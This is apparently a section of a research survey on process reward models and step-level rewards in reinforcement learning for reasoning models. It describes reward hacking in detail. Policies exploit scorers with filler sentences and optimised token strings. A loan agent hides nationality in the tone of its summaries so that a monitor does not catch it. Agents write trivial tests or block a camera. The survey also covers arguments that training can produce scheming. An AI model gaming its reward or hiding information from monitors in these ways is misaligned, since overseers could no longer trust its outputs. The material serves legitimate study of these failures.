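Researchers have offered three explanations for the weakness of rollout labels. The first is that labels based on only eight rollouts per step are noisy. The second is that the labels depend on the model that completes the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues argue that they will transfer badly to steps written by other models. The third is that a success probability doesn't measure whether a step is correct, so even perfect estimates would be the wrong labels.

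Xie and colleagues found that neither using more rollouts, which would remove sampling noise, nor choosing a better completer, which might fix the second problem, helped much. They compared rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, using seven completers with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Agreement ranged only from 61% to 67%, and the largest completer agreed with the human labels less often (63%) than the smallest (66%). A stronger model makes fewer mistakes after a sound step, but it also corrects more faulty steps.

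In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) reduced sampling noise with less compute by running about 20 rollouts from prefixes with middling success rates and about 7 from those that nearly always succeeded or failed. Their scorer generally helped other models reach more right answers than one trained on PRM800K did. But they judged it by answers, which the best-of-8 reversal shows can be a poor guide to error detection, so it remains unclear whether better estimates of success help a scorer find faulty steps.

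Xie and colleagues call their remedy noise correction. A language model checks whether each successful rollout succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This raised a scorer's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the scorer several times, each time replacing any label that differed sharply from the scorer's prediction. F1 rose to 57.4, slightly above what the Qwen team had achieved with human labels. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 75.9%.

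The rollouts discarded in the first stage are good evidence about the policy's chance of success, so "noise" is a misleading name for them. The information that the step was wrong comes from a model that reads the reasoning. The retraining stage is closer to real noise correction, because it adds no new judge and relies on what the scorer has learned from other examples and from pretraining. This supports the view that pretrained knowledge can correct some of a judge's errors, although the retraining started from labels that a judge had already cleaned.

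Results with different thresholds for hard labels also suggest that the main problem is the training target. The Qwen team tried counting a step as correct only if more than a certain fraction of its eight rollouts succeeded. Error detection got worse as they raised the fraction, and worked best when a single successful rollout was enough. A strict rule marks sound steps as wrong when the rest of the problem is hard. The lenient rule is closer to a test of whether the work so far can still lead to a correct answer, though that is still different from whether the work is right.

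### Outcome labels with a different target

The most direct evidence about the target is from September 2026. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe a scorer that tracks whether a solution currently contains an unresolved error. For each step $t$, it predicts a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution is valid after step $t$, then

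$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

starting from $p_0 = 1$. For example, a first step with a 0.6 chance of breaking the solution lowers $p$ to 0.4. If the next step can't break anything and has a 0.5 chance of repairing the damage, $p$ rises to 0.7.

Human labels can set a target for $p_t$ at any step, but an outcome label sets one only for the last step. The outcome label still trains the earlier break and repair predictions, because the final $p_t$ depends on all of them. When Gan and colleagues blocked this training of earlier predictions in a scorer trained on both kinds of label, its F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8. Copying the final score to every step teaches a scorer to give a low score to a sound opening on a hard problem. With the new method, the score can stay high until something goes wrong.

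Gan and colleagues compared scorers built on a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column averages best-of-$N$ accuracy over six policies and several values of $N$.

| Scorer | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-$N$ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score copied to every step | Outcome | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| Each step classified separately | Human | 56.6 | 69.1% |
| Break and repair | Outcome | 56.2 | 74.2% |
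| Break and repair | Both | 65.8 | 74.4% |

The first two rows show the same reversal that the Qwen team found, with a wider gap. But more than half of the gap comes from a single policy, and Gan and colleagues selected solutions by the score of their last step, the rule that best suits success predictions.

The third row shows the best result here for outcome labels. The scorer, trained without human step labels, found errors about as well as one trained on a fifth of PRM800K. This is evidence that outcome labels can teach a scorer to locate mistakes, and suggests that much of the earlier failure came from asking scorers for a forecast.

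This result doesn't overturn the information argument, because the outcome labels didn't come only from an answer checker. The dataset's creators had also ranked solutions with a reward model, the same 72-billion-parameter ORM that scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, and kept those it scored with confidence. Gan and colleagues say this filtering helps to remove solutions that reach the right answer but contain unresolved errors. The F1 scores also combine all kinds of faulty solution, so a scorer can gain many points by locating the errors that led to wrong answers, which the checker had already rejected.

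Combining outcome labels with a few human ones worked better than using either source alone. With human labels only, the break-and-repair scorer reached an F1 of 58.3, and adding outcome labels raised this by 7.5 points. Other scorers have made better use of human labels by writing an analysis of each step before judging it. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write analyses of steps from PRM800K, kept those whose verdicts matched the human labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer to write similar analyses. After further training to prefer analyses with correct verdicts, the scorer reached 70.4. On PRMBench, a second test of error detection, it scored 66.8, compared with 58.3 for a scorer trained on PRM800K without written analysis and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd's scorer.

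A capable model may not need step labels. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o1-mini to find the first wrong step, and it scored 87.9.

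## How learned step scores hold up when a model is trained against them

ProcessBench tests a scorer on solutions that other models wrote without access to its scores. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy changes what it writes in response to the scores. A scorer that makes few mistakes on a benchmark can therefore make many on the text that training produces. These mistakes can ruin a training run even when the policy gets no reward for padding its solutions.

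### Why training finds a scorer's overestimates

A policy trained on step scores can learn to write the steps that the scorer overrates, even if the scorer has no overall bias. Suppose the policy can write ten different next steps, each with a true chance of success of 0.50. The scorer's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten scores will then average about 0.65. Training on the scores makes that step more likely, although it is no better than the other nine. With a hundred possible steps, the highest score averages about 0.75.

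*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves a version of this for methods in which a policy learns from a critic's estimates. The proof compares a small update that follows the critic with an ideal one that follows the true values. The first update raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the ideal update does, but raises the true value no more than the ideal update does. So unless the critic underestimates the value of the policy produced by the ideal update, it will overestimate the value of the policy trained on its own estimates. The same bias appeared in simulated control tasks, where training two critics and using the lower estimate greatly reduced it.

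An ordinary critic keeps learning from the policy's latest attempts, so the disappointing results of an overrated step can eventually correct its score. A frozen PRM gets no such correction. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length. As the policy changes, it produces text less and less like the PRM's training data, and the PRM has to extrapolate. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in whole-response reward models in 2022 and found that optimising against such a model eventually made the true results worse, and that a larger reward model only delayed the decline.

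Overestimates cancel out if the scores serve only as a baseline or as potentials that end at zero. The errors affect training when the scores add to the total reward or are used to choose which response the model is trained to prefer.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a scorer trained on the outcomes of 10,000 rollouts to predict success rates. The scorer was then used to rank pairs of the policy's responses for training. The predicted reward kept rising on validation data, while the actual success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy had drifted too far from the scorer's training data, or that 10,000 rollouts were too few.

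### Scores for altered solutions

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers from two developers, Skywork and Qwen, under increasing pressure. Skywork's scorers predict the chance of success, which makes them closer to a value function than Qwen's, so the paper used the score after the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's scorer, trained on consensus-filtered labels, identifies the first wrong step, so the paper used the lowest step score.

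The researchers first had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench or the questions they answer. Some changes kept the meaning, while others introduced a fault. The table gives the average change in score for the two developers' 7-billion-parameter scorers.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
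| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording rightly had little or no effect on either scorer's scores. The two scorers differed most on unfounded assumptions, such as a solution about remainders that assumes two numbers are both greater than 20. If such an insertion leaves the final answer right, an exact predictor of success should give the same score, and Skywork's score barely changed. Changing the numbers in the question usually makes the old answer wrong, so an exact predictor should then give a score near zero, but Skywork's average fell by only 0.45.

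The paper's averages for replaced questions conflict with its text, in which Skywork's scorer penalises the mismatch heavily and Qwen's penalises it little, so that comparison is unreliable. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning. This is too strong for Qwen's scorer, whose scores changed sharply in response to two of the four kinds of fault.

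### Strings optimised to raise the score

Next, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They optimised each string on eight solutions from 2024 and tested it on eight others from 2025. A string of 100 tokens raised the average score that Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter scorer gave the new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The whole increase was an error, because the string contained no mathematics that could repair the solutions.

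The larger Skywork scorer's scores rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39, and Qwen's fell slightly with the longest string. These results may overstate how robust the larger scorers are. On the eight solutions used for the search, Qwen's average was 0.66 without a string and 0.44 with the best 100-token string, so the search failed to find even a string that left the average unchanged. The strings also came after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen. With eight solutions in each set, the results show that one small scorer has a serious weakness, but give little evidence of how common such weaknesses are.

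### Reinforcement learning on the score alone

A policy in training has access only to the scores, not to the scorer's internals. To test whether it would still learn exploits, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using a scorer's rating as the only reward.

With Skywork's small scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

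To see what Skywork's scorer had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Rephrasing had barely affected ordinary solutions in the earlier test, although that test used the larger Skywork scorer.

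Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content. But the policy still solved almost none of its training problems, so that content can't have been much better at producing right answers. Rephrasing also keeps a solution's general structure, which the scorer may have overrated too. The 43% figure may therefore understate how much of the gain was spurious.

The two runs failed for different reasons. Skywork's scorer misjudged the chance of success it was meant to estimate, since a solution with a wrong final answer has none. Qwen's scorer made no clear error. As with PURE, the lowest step score was high because the policy had written only one step, and that step was harmless. Requiring an answer could block that exploit, but it wouldn't fix Skywork's scorer.

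### How far the result generalises

The experiment's design made the policy unusually likely to exploit the scorer. With 1.5 billion parameters, the policy could solve hardly any of the problems, so it had little chance of raising its score through better mathematics. On easier problems, it could have raised its score by improving at mathematics as well as by exploiting the scorer. The researchers also left out the answer checker, which most developers with an answer key would use. The result is strong evidence against using these scorers as the only reward for problems beyond the policy's ability, but weaker evidence about how quickly they fail elsewhere.

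The information argument concerned exact predictors and the judge's blind spots. The Skywork run shows that an outcome-trained scorer can also make errors of its own. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 that a few lines of code can check, yet the learned scorer gave high marks to solutions that this check would have rejected. Using a scorer in place of its judge can therefore *reduce* oversight, because the policy can exploit the scorer's errors as well as the judge's.

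This also weakens the hope that pretrained knowledge will make a scorer better than its labels. Suppose a scorer rates some cheats that pass the outcome check lower than its labels would, and rates some kinds of nonsense higher. Training will steer the policy away from those cheats, which is good, but also towards the nonsense.

Scorers with other kinds of label can be exploited too. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a scorer trained on step labels with one trained without them, and policies exploited both. The policy trained on the supervised scorer eventually wrote empty or nonsensical responses. The one trained on the unsupervised scorer lasted substantially longer before it began ending its responses after a single step. In a further run, the trivial responses disappeared, but the policy put its whole solution into one long step.

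Short experiments can miss such failures. Without rules about format, the outcome-only checker that Rahman and colleagues tested seemed to work until about training step 400, then collapsed. Their step-by-step checkers had failed long before that. But once they added the rules, a policy trained on their best step checker outperformed one trained on known answers. A learned scorer can provide a useful reward, at least for a while, if developers find and block the easy exploits.

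*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate these models by their effect on the policies that learn from them. *Reward Under Attack* supports this. Qwen's scorer did well at finding errors, but a policy trained against it attempted no mathematics.

### Retraining the scorer during the run

When a scorer fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, the obvious remedy is to keep training it on the policy's new work. Doing this with human labels or rollouts takes a lot of labor or computation. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that avoids this extra work. It uses an implicit PRM, which learns from marks on whole solutions and gives a reward for each token. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and an answer checker or test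 suite marks them. The policy and the scorer both learn from these marks, so retraining the scorer needs no additional labels.

To test whether retraining matters, Cui and colleagues took a scorer trained in advance on 500,000 examples, then froze it in one run and updated it in another. The frozen scorer was highly accurate at first in telling right solutions from wrong ones, but gradually got worse during training, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated scorer also did better. This is direct evidence that drift was part of the problem and that fresh labels reduce it.

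The best scorer in the comparison began as a copy of the policy's initial model, with no advance training, and learned only from the policy's solutions. With this scorer, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone. Gains with three other algorithms ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 points.

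Retraining is especially important for PRIME because its step rewards don't cancel. In a simplified version that the paper analyses, the credit for the step taken at prefix $s_t$ is

$$R + \sum_{l \ge t} r_\phi(a_l) = R + r_\phi(y) - q(s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the checker's score, $r_\phi(a_l)$ is the scorer's reward for a single step, $r_\phi(y)$ is its rating of the complete solution, and $q(s_t)$ is the sum of its rewards up to $s_t$. Since $q(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the next step, it is only a baseline, and on average the policy learns from $R + r_\phi(y)$. This is reward shaping without the final subtraction of $r_\phi(y)$, so a policy can increase its reward by producing solutions that the scorer overrates.

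Cui and colleagues also tried using the scorer only as a baseline, with the credit $R - q(s_t)$. The policy averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.0% without the scorer and 37.8% with the full credit. The full credit differs from the baseline-only credit by exactly $r_\phi(y)$, the part of the reward that a policy can exploit, so two-thirds of the small gain from using the scorer came from that part.

PRIME's updates pull the scorer back towards the judge, whether the scorer's errors were harmful or useful, so they would also gradually remove any pretrained tendency to give low scores to cheats that the judge passes. The evidence for PRIME also consists of final answers and test results, and Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy's reasoning became sounder.

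### Letting the answer checker decide first

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the scorer's influence instead of updating it. GRPO gets no signal from a problem when all the sampled solutions fail, because each solution's score equals the group average. If each solution has a 5% chance of success, about two-thirds of groups of eight fail entirely. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH, all the sampled solutions initially failed for 45.6% of problems.

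VeriGate uses the step scorer only on problems where all the solutions in a group fail. Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the average for the group. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the policy learns from the answer checker alone.

The researchers tested this with Qwen's scorer and also tried multiplying the step scores together to get a single reward for the whole solution. The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on six mathematics benchmarks.

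| How the step scores become a reward | Scorer alone | Scorer only where all solutions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of this and later scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate prevented most of the damage, but the step scores themselves made only a modest contribution. GRPO without a step scorer averaged 24.8%. Agrawal and colleagues report that this policy improved on GRPO by about 20% on average. That figure is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark, and most of it comes from AMC, a set of competition problems on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average gain over GRPO was 3.0 percentage points. A corrected version of GRPO, also without a step scorer, reached 26.6%.

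Step scores helped more when the policy trained only on problems it had failed on every attempt. The gated method averaged 24.7% and the product of step scores 23.4%, compared with 14.9% for ordinary GRPO. So even an exploitable scorer can provide useful guidance when the checker rejects every attempt.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that their credits don't change if a trick multiplies every summed reward in a group by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds 0.1 to every step score, because that adds 1.0 to the sum at the start of a ten-step solution but only 0.1 at its last step. Summing the scores also brings back the incentive to write long solutions.

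The evidence that VeriGate improves reasoning has a similar limit. On hard problems, the policy trained on the product of Qwen's scores averaged 0.51 by Qwen's scorer but only 0.03 by Math-Shepherd's. The gated policy averaged 0.20 by Qwen's scorer and 0.14 by Math-Shepherd's. The first policy had evidently learned habits that raised its scores only with Qwen's scorer. But the two policies had nearly the same success rate with the answer checker, 1.7% and 1.6%, so the evidence that the gated policy reasons better is its higher score from Math-Shepherd's scorer, which is also learned.

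The gate has the same drawback for oversight as potential-based shaping. In the coding agent example, a group of attempts will often contain a cheat that passes the tests and an honest repair that fails them. The test results then determine which attempt is rewarded, so the policy learns to cheat even if the step scorer would have detected the cheat.

### When verified rewards restrain a scorer

Developers can also add verified rewards to step scores on every problem. Whether this prevents exploitation depends on what the policy has to lose. Suppose the reward is the checker's score plus $\alpha$ times the step scorer's rating. An exploit raises the rating from 0.3 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to zero. It pays if

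$$0.6\,\alpha > 0.4$$

or if $\alpha$ is above about 0.67. For a problem that the policy never solves, the right-hand side is zero, so the exploit pays at any positive weight. Simply adding the answer checker would therefore have done little to protect the policy that *Reward Under Attack* trained on AIME problems. VeriGate also gives the scorer full control on exactly the problems where exploitation costs nothing. Its protection comes from the other problems, because the same network learns from both, and from the fact that the checker takes over as soon as one solution succeeds.

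This may explain why results with mixed rewards vary. PURE remained stable when a tenth of the problems had verified answers. Agrawal and colleagues added the checker's verdict to the score of every step and found no consistent improvement as they increased the verdict's weight. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, 44.1% of the video-editing agent's attempts were cut off before they finished when it received both outcome rewards and step rewards with a fixed weight, compared with 0.3% when it received outcome rewards alone.

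### Why DeepSeek dropped step scorers

The best-known report from a large developer is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. It lists PRMs among the approaches that didn't work out. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labeling doesn't scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, and noted that retraining the PRM would use more resources and complicate the training process.

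The developers concluded that process reward models (PRMs) are good at choosing among finished responses and guiding searches, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. They give no measurements in their account, and they caution that their failures don't show that the approach can't work.

PRIME, which followed within weeks, addresses some of these objections. It gives rewards to tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and it retrains the scorer on outcome scores that are already needed to train the policy. But it doesn't solve the problem of telling whether a step is correct, because its scorer learns only from outcomes.

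Later work has not clearly overturned DeepSeek's judgment. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that PRMs often beat outcome models at selecting solutions, but that PRMs have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning and exploitation can be severe. The evidence for the newer defences comes from models much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. VeriGate's policies had at most 7 billion and PRIME's at most 32 billion.

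For tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-written training data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. Stopping early limits how far the policy can move towards the scorer's errors, but also how much the policy can learn.

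## Step rewards that draw on a second source of judgment

A step reward can correct a judge's blind spots only if some of its information comes from another source, such as human step labels or consensus filtering. But the training method determines whether that information has any effect. When a scorer that recognised cheating was used as a shaping potential, cheating was still the best policy because later rewards cancelled the penalty.

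### Approval given in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to stop later rewards from overriding an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic in that it adjusts each action only according to the reward for that action. To keep the agent from ignoring the future altogether, an overseer rates how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. In state $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest

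$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to predict an action's consequences without observing them.

Suppose a reviewer in the coding agent example gives an approval score of 0.60 to a step that begins an honest repair and 0.10 to a step that begins the cheat. Under MONA, the test suite's result counts only towards the last step. The first step's credit is therefore just the reviewer's score, so training favours the honest repair.

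The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. The agent can still gain from a single bad action that looks good to the overseer, such as flattering a user or hard-coding test answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to detect, provided developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, says in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly this. The term has since drifted towards meaning any feedback on single steps, even when training maximises the sum of the step rewards. Ought's argument for supervising process doesn't automatically apply to the newer meaning.

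### What the experiments changed

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. By construction, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

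The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

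In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were correct, but its instructions didn't mention coverage. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested a list that was already sorted and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on hidden tests.

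Both training methods used exactly the same feedback in these experiments, so MONA's advantage came from keeping the second step's reward away from the first step, not from additional information. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded. The results were much the same, which supports this explanation, since the monitor's judgment evidently contributed little.

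The overseer may have mattered more in the programming task. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since these are correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably rated thorough tests higher despite its instructions, and that if it had rated only correctness, the result would depend on what the agent already tended to write. The team didn't run that version.

The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recovered the final rates from the published training data:

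| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always used it at the start of training, which shows that the method changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries. But the approval in this experiment was unrealistically good, because the researchers had solved the task under the correct reward and used the exact values of the resulting policy.

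### When approval depends on outcomes

Suppose the coding agent's reviewer stops reading the steps and instead runs the rest of the task from each one and reports how often the tests pass. The cheating step now gets an approval of 0.95 and the honest one 0.60, so even a completely myopic agent will learn to cheat.

The algebra is the same for any task. If the approval is the value of the next state $s'$ under some policy $\mu$, the quantity that MONA maximises is

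$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^\mu(s')\right] = Q^\mu(s,a)$$

which is the action-value under $\mu$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing actions this way earns at least as much observed reward as $\mu$ does. If $\mu$ already earns the most possible, so does the agent. They offer these results as evidence that myopic agents can be capable. When the judge is flawed, the same results show how the hack returns, because the policy with the highest observed reward is the one that cheats.

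Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval based on observed consequences, which is the kind of approval a PRM trained on rollout labels provides. They cite Math-Shepherd among the excluded methods.

They also tested the problem directly in the loan task by replacing the monitor's rating with a frozen model's decision based on the summary. The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but it did react to the summary's tone. The agent learned to use tone to convey the applicant's nationality, although its training was still myopic.

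Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options from pure foresight to observed results, in rough order of safety. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help *them* finish the task. A somewhat less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Overseers could also ask a prediction market, but traders might notice the hints about nationality and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it works. Next is simulating the rest of the task with the overseer acting, followed by simulating it with the agent acting. In the last option, the overseer waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

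Step rewards can also depend on outcomes through a human overseer's predictions. Filan raises an objection that goes back to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An AI system is writing a book, and an overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. If the overseer foresees a bestseller but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda, approval rewards the first step of a long-term scheme. The problem comes from partial foresight, because the overseer wouldn't have approved without foreseeing the bestseller and would have objected if they had also foreseen the propaganda.

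Lindner accepts that such a scheme could earn the highest approval. But the agent would have to find it during training without its eventual payoff reinforcing it, and Lindner finds it hard to think of realistic cases where someone predicts the result well but misses how it comes about. Filan suggests a case where the agent hands the job to another optimiser, such as a company with a profit target. The overseer can predict that the company will meet its target, but not how.

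Heath took a first step towards testing approval from a learned model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. Because the labels distinguished the two behaviours, they contained information that the flawed reward lacked. The best run had no hacking, but only 11.9% of attempts showed the intended behaviour. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and the loan task remains the direct evidence of how it can fail.

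### Whether foresight can guide a capable agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that nearly all current kinds of reward function will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. The argument mainly concerns future systems that learn as brains do, but Byrnes thinks it also applies to language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

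Byrnes agrees that approval in advance solves a narrower problem, because training no longer reinforces misconduct for the results it brings. But the agent may still acquire long-term goals. To predict approval, it has to predict what the overseer expects to happen, and it could come to want some of those outcomes for their own sake. Training will strengthen such a goal as long as it helps the agent win approval. Pursuing the goal and winning approval may conflict only in an unfamiliar situation, when a correction could come too late.

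One reply is that this is possible but not inevitable, and that ordinary training reinforces long-term goals far more directly. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to remove an incentive, and they warn that a model with a stable character might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

Byrnes's stronger objection is that such an agent would be of little use. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The overseer may find this sensible. But the agent cares only about approval, so the overseer must pick out this question from thousands of others that sound equally sensible and wouldn't help. That could require nearly as much knowledge of the project as the agent has. Requests for information are especially hard to judge, since the overseer can't tell whether the agent lacks the knowledge it asks for.

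Lindner is more optimistic because judging an idea is often easier than having it. Lindner regularly sees research proposals that are clearly good but that Lindner would not have thought of, and expects an agent trained on such judgments could become a better researcher than its overseer. Teams of experts, or overseers with AI assistance, could judge longer and more complicated steps. Farquhar and colleagues still expect some loss of performance. They doubt that MONA would have found AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled leading Go players. In January 2025 they advised developers to rely on monitoring for the systems that existed then and to keep MONA for more capable ones.

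The experiments can't settle this disagreement. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so the overseer needed almost no context.

### Steps checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant needs no sense of the wider project to check a step. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train language models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every inference. A Lean proof consists of tactics, commands that each reduce the statement to be proved to simpler ones. Lean reports which tactics cause errors, and Kim and Yun turn these reports into a score for each tactic:

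$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof} \\ d_1 & \text{if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error} \\ d_2 & \text{if the proof fails and the tactic is at or after the first error} \end{cases}$$

The step check adds no information about an accepted proof, because Lean, unlike an answer checker, accepts a proof only after verifying every step. It does add information about failed proofs. If the third of five tactics causes the first error, outcome-only training penalizes all five equally, while the step scores separate the two valid tactics from the rest.

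A valid tactic may still be useless, for example if it replaces the goal with a harder one. To turn a tactic's score into credit, Kim and Yun subtract the share of attempts at the theorem that succeeded, then add the result to the outcome credit for the tactic's first token. If every attempt fails, that share is zero, so any positive $d_1$ rewards each valid tactic whether or not it makes progress. Kim and Yun interpret their scores as approximating potential-based shaping, but the shaping guarantee doesn't apply because they leave later rewards out of each tactic's credit. They left them out because including them made training unstable.

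They tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter provers. The table shows the share of theorems each prover proved within 64 attempts, before and after this training.

| Prover | MiniF2F (competition problems) | ProofNet (university mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | 56.7% → 59.2% | 19.1% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | 57.2% → 57.8% | 17.7% → 18.5% |

With 32 attempts, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 points. These gains include the effect of the outcome reward, so the tactic scores account for only part of them. Kim and Yun report that adding the tactic scores worked better than training on the outcome reward alone in most settings.

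The scores take little extra computation, since the run of Lean that checks the proof also reports the errors. It is also very hard to get an invalid tactic scored as valid. The main weakness is that someone may have translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass both checks. Most work people want from AI systems, including nearly all of the coding agent's, also has no formal rules that define an acceptable step.

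### Judgments from a model's own knowledge

Where no such rules exist, a language model can judge the steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a scorer whose training used neither step labels nor known answers. The researchers put a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step. They then read off the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigned to those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

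$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

For example, suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error.

The model judges several solutions in one text, so its earlier verdicts serve as examples for later ones. A copy of the model then learns to predict error positions that score well. This raised accuracy on ProcessBench by up to 15 percentage points over having the same model judge one solution at a time. When the scorer chose among 256 solutions from a small Llama model, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the scorer as its reward gave 4% higher accuracy than training on verified answers.

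The information here must come from what the model learned earlier, since this stage adds no labels. The researchers state that the model's earlier training included no step labels either, though it may well have included other training on mathematics. Because such a scorer doesn't learn from the outcome judge, it can reject a step that the judge would accept. But if the model is consistently wrong about something, nothing in the scorer's training corrects it. Judging solutions together also made the score too high when every solution had its first error at the same position, and the researchers had to correct for this.

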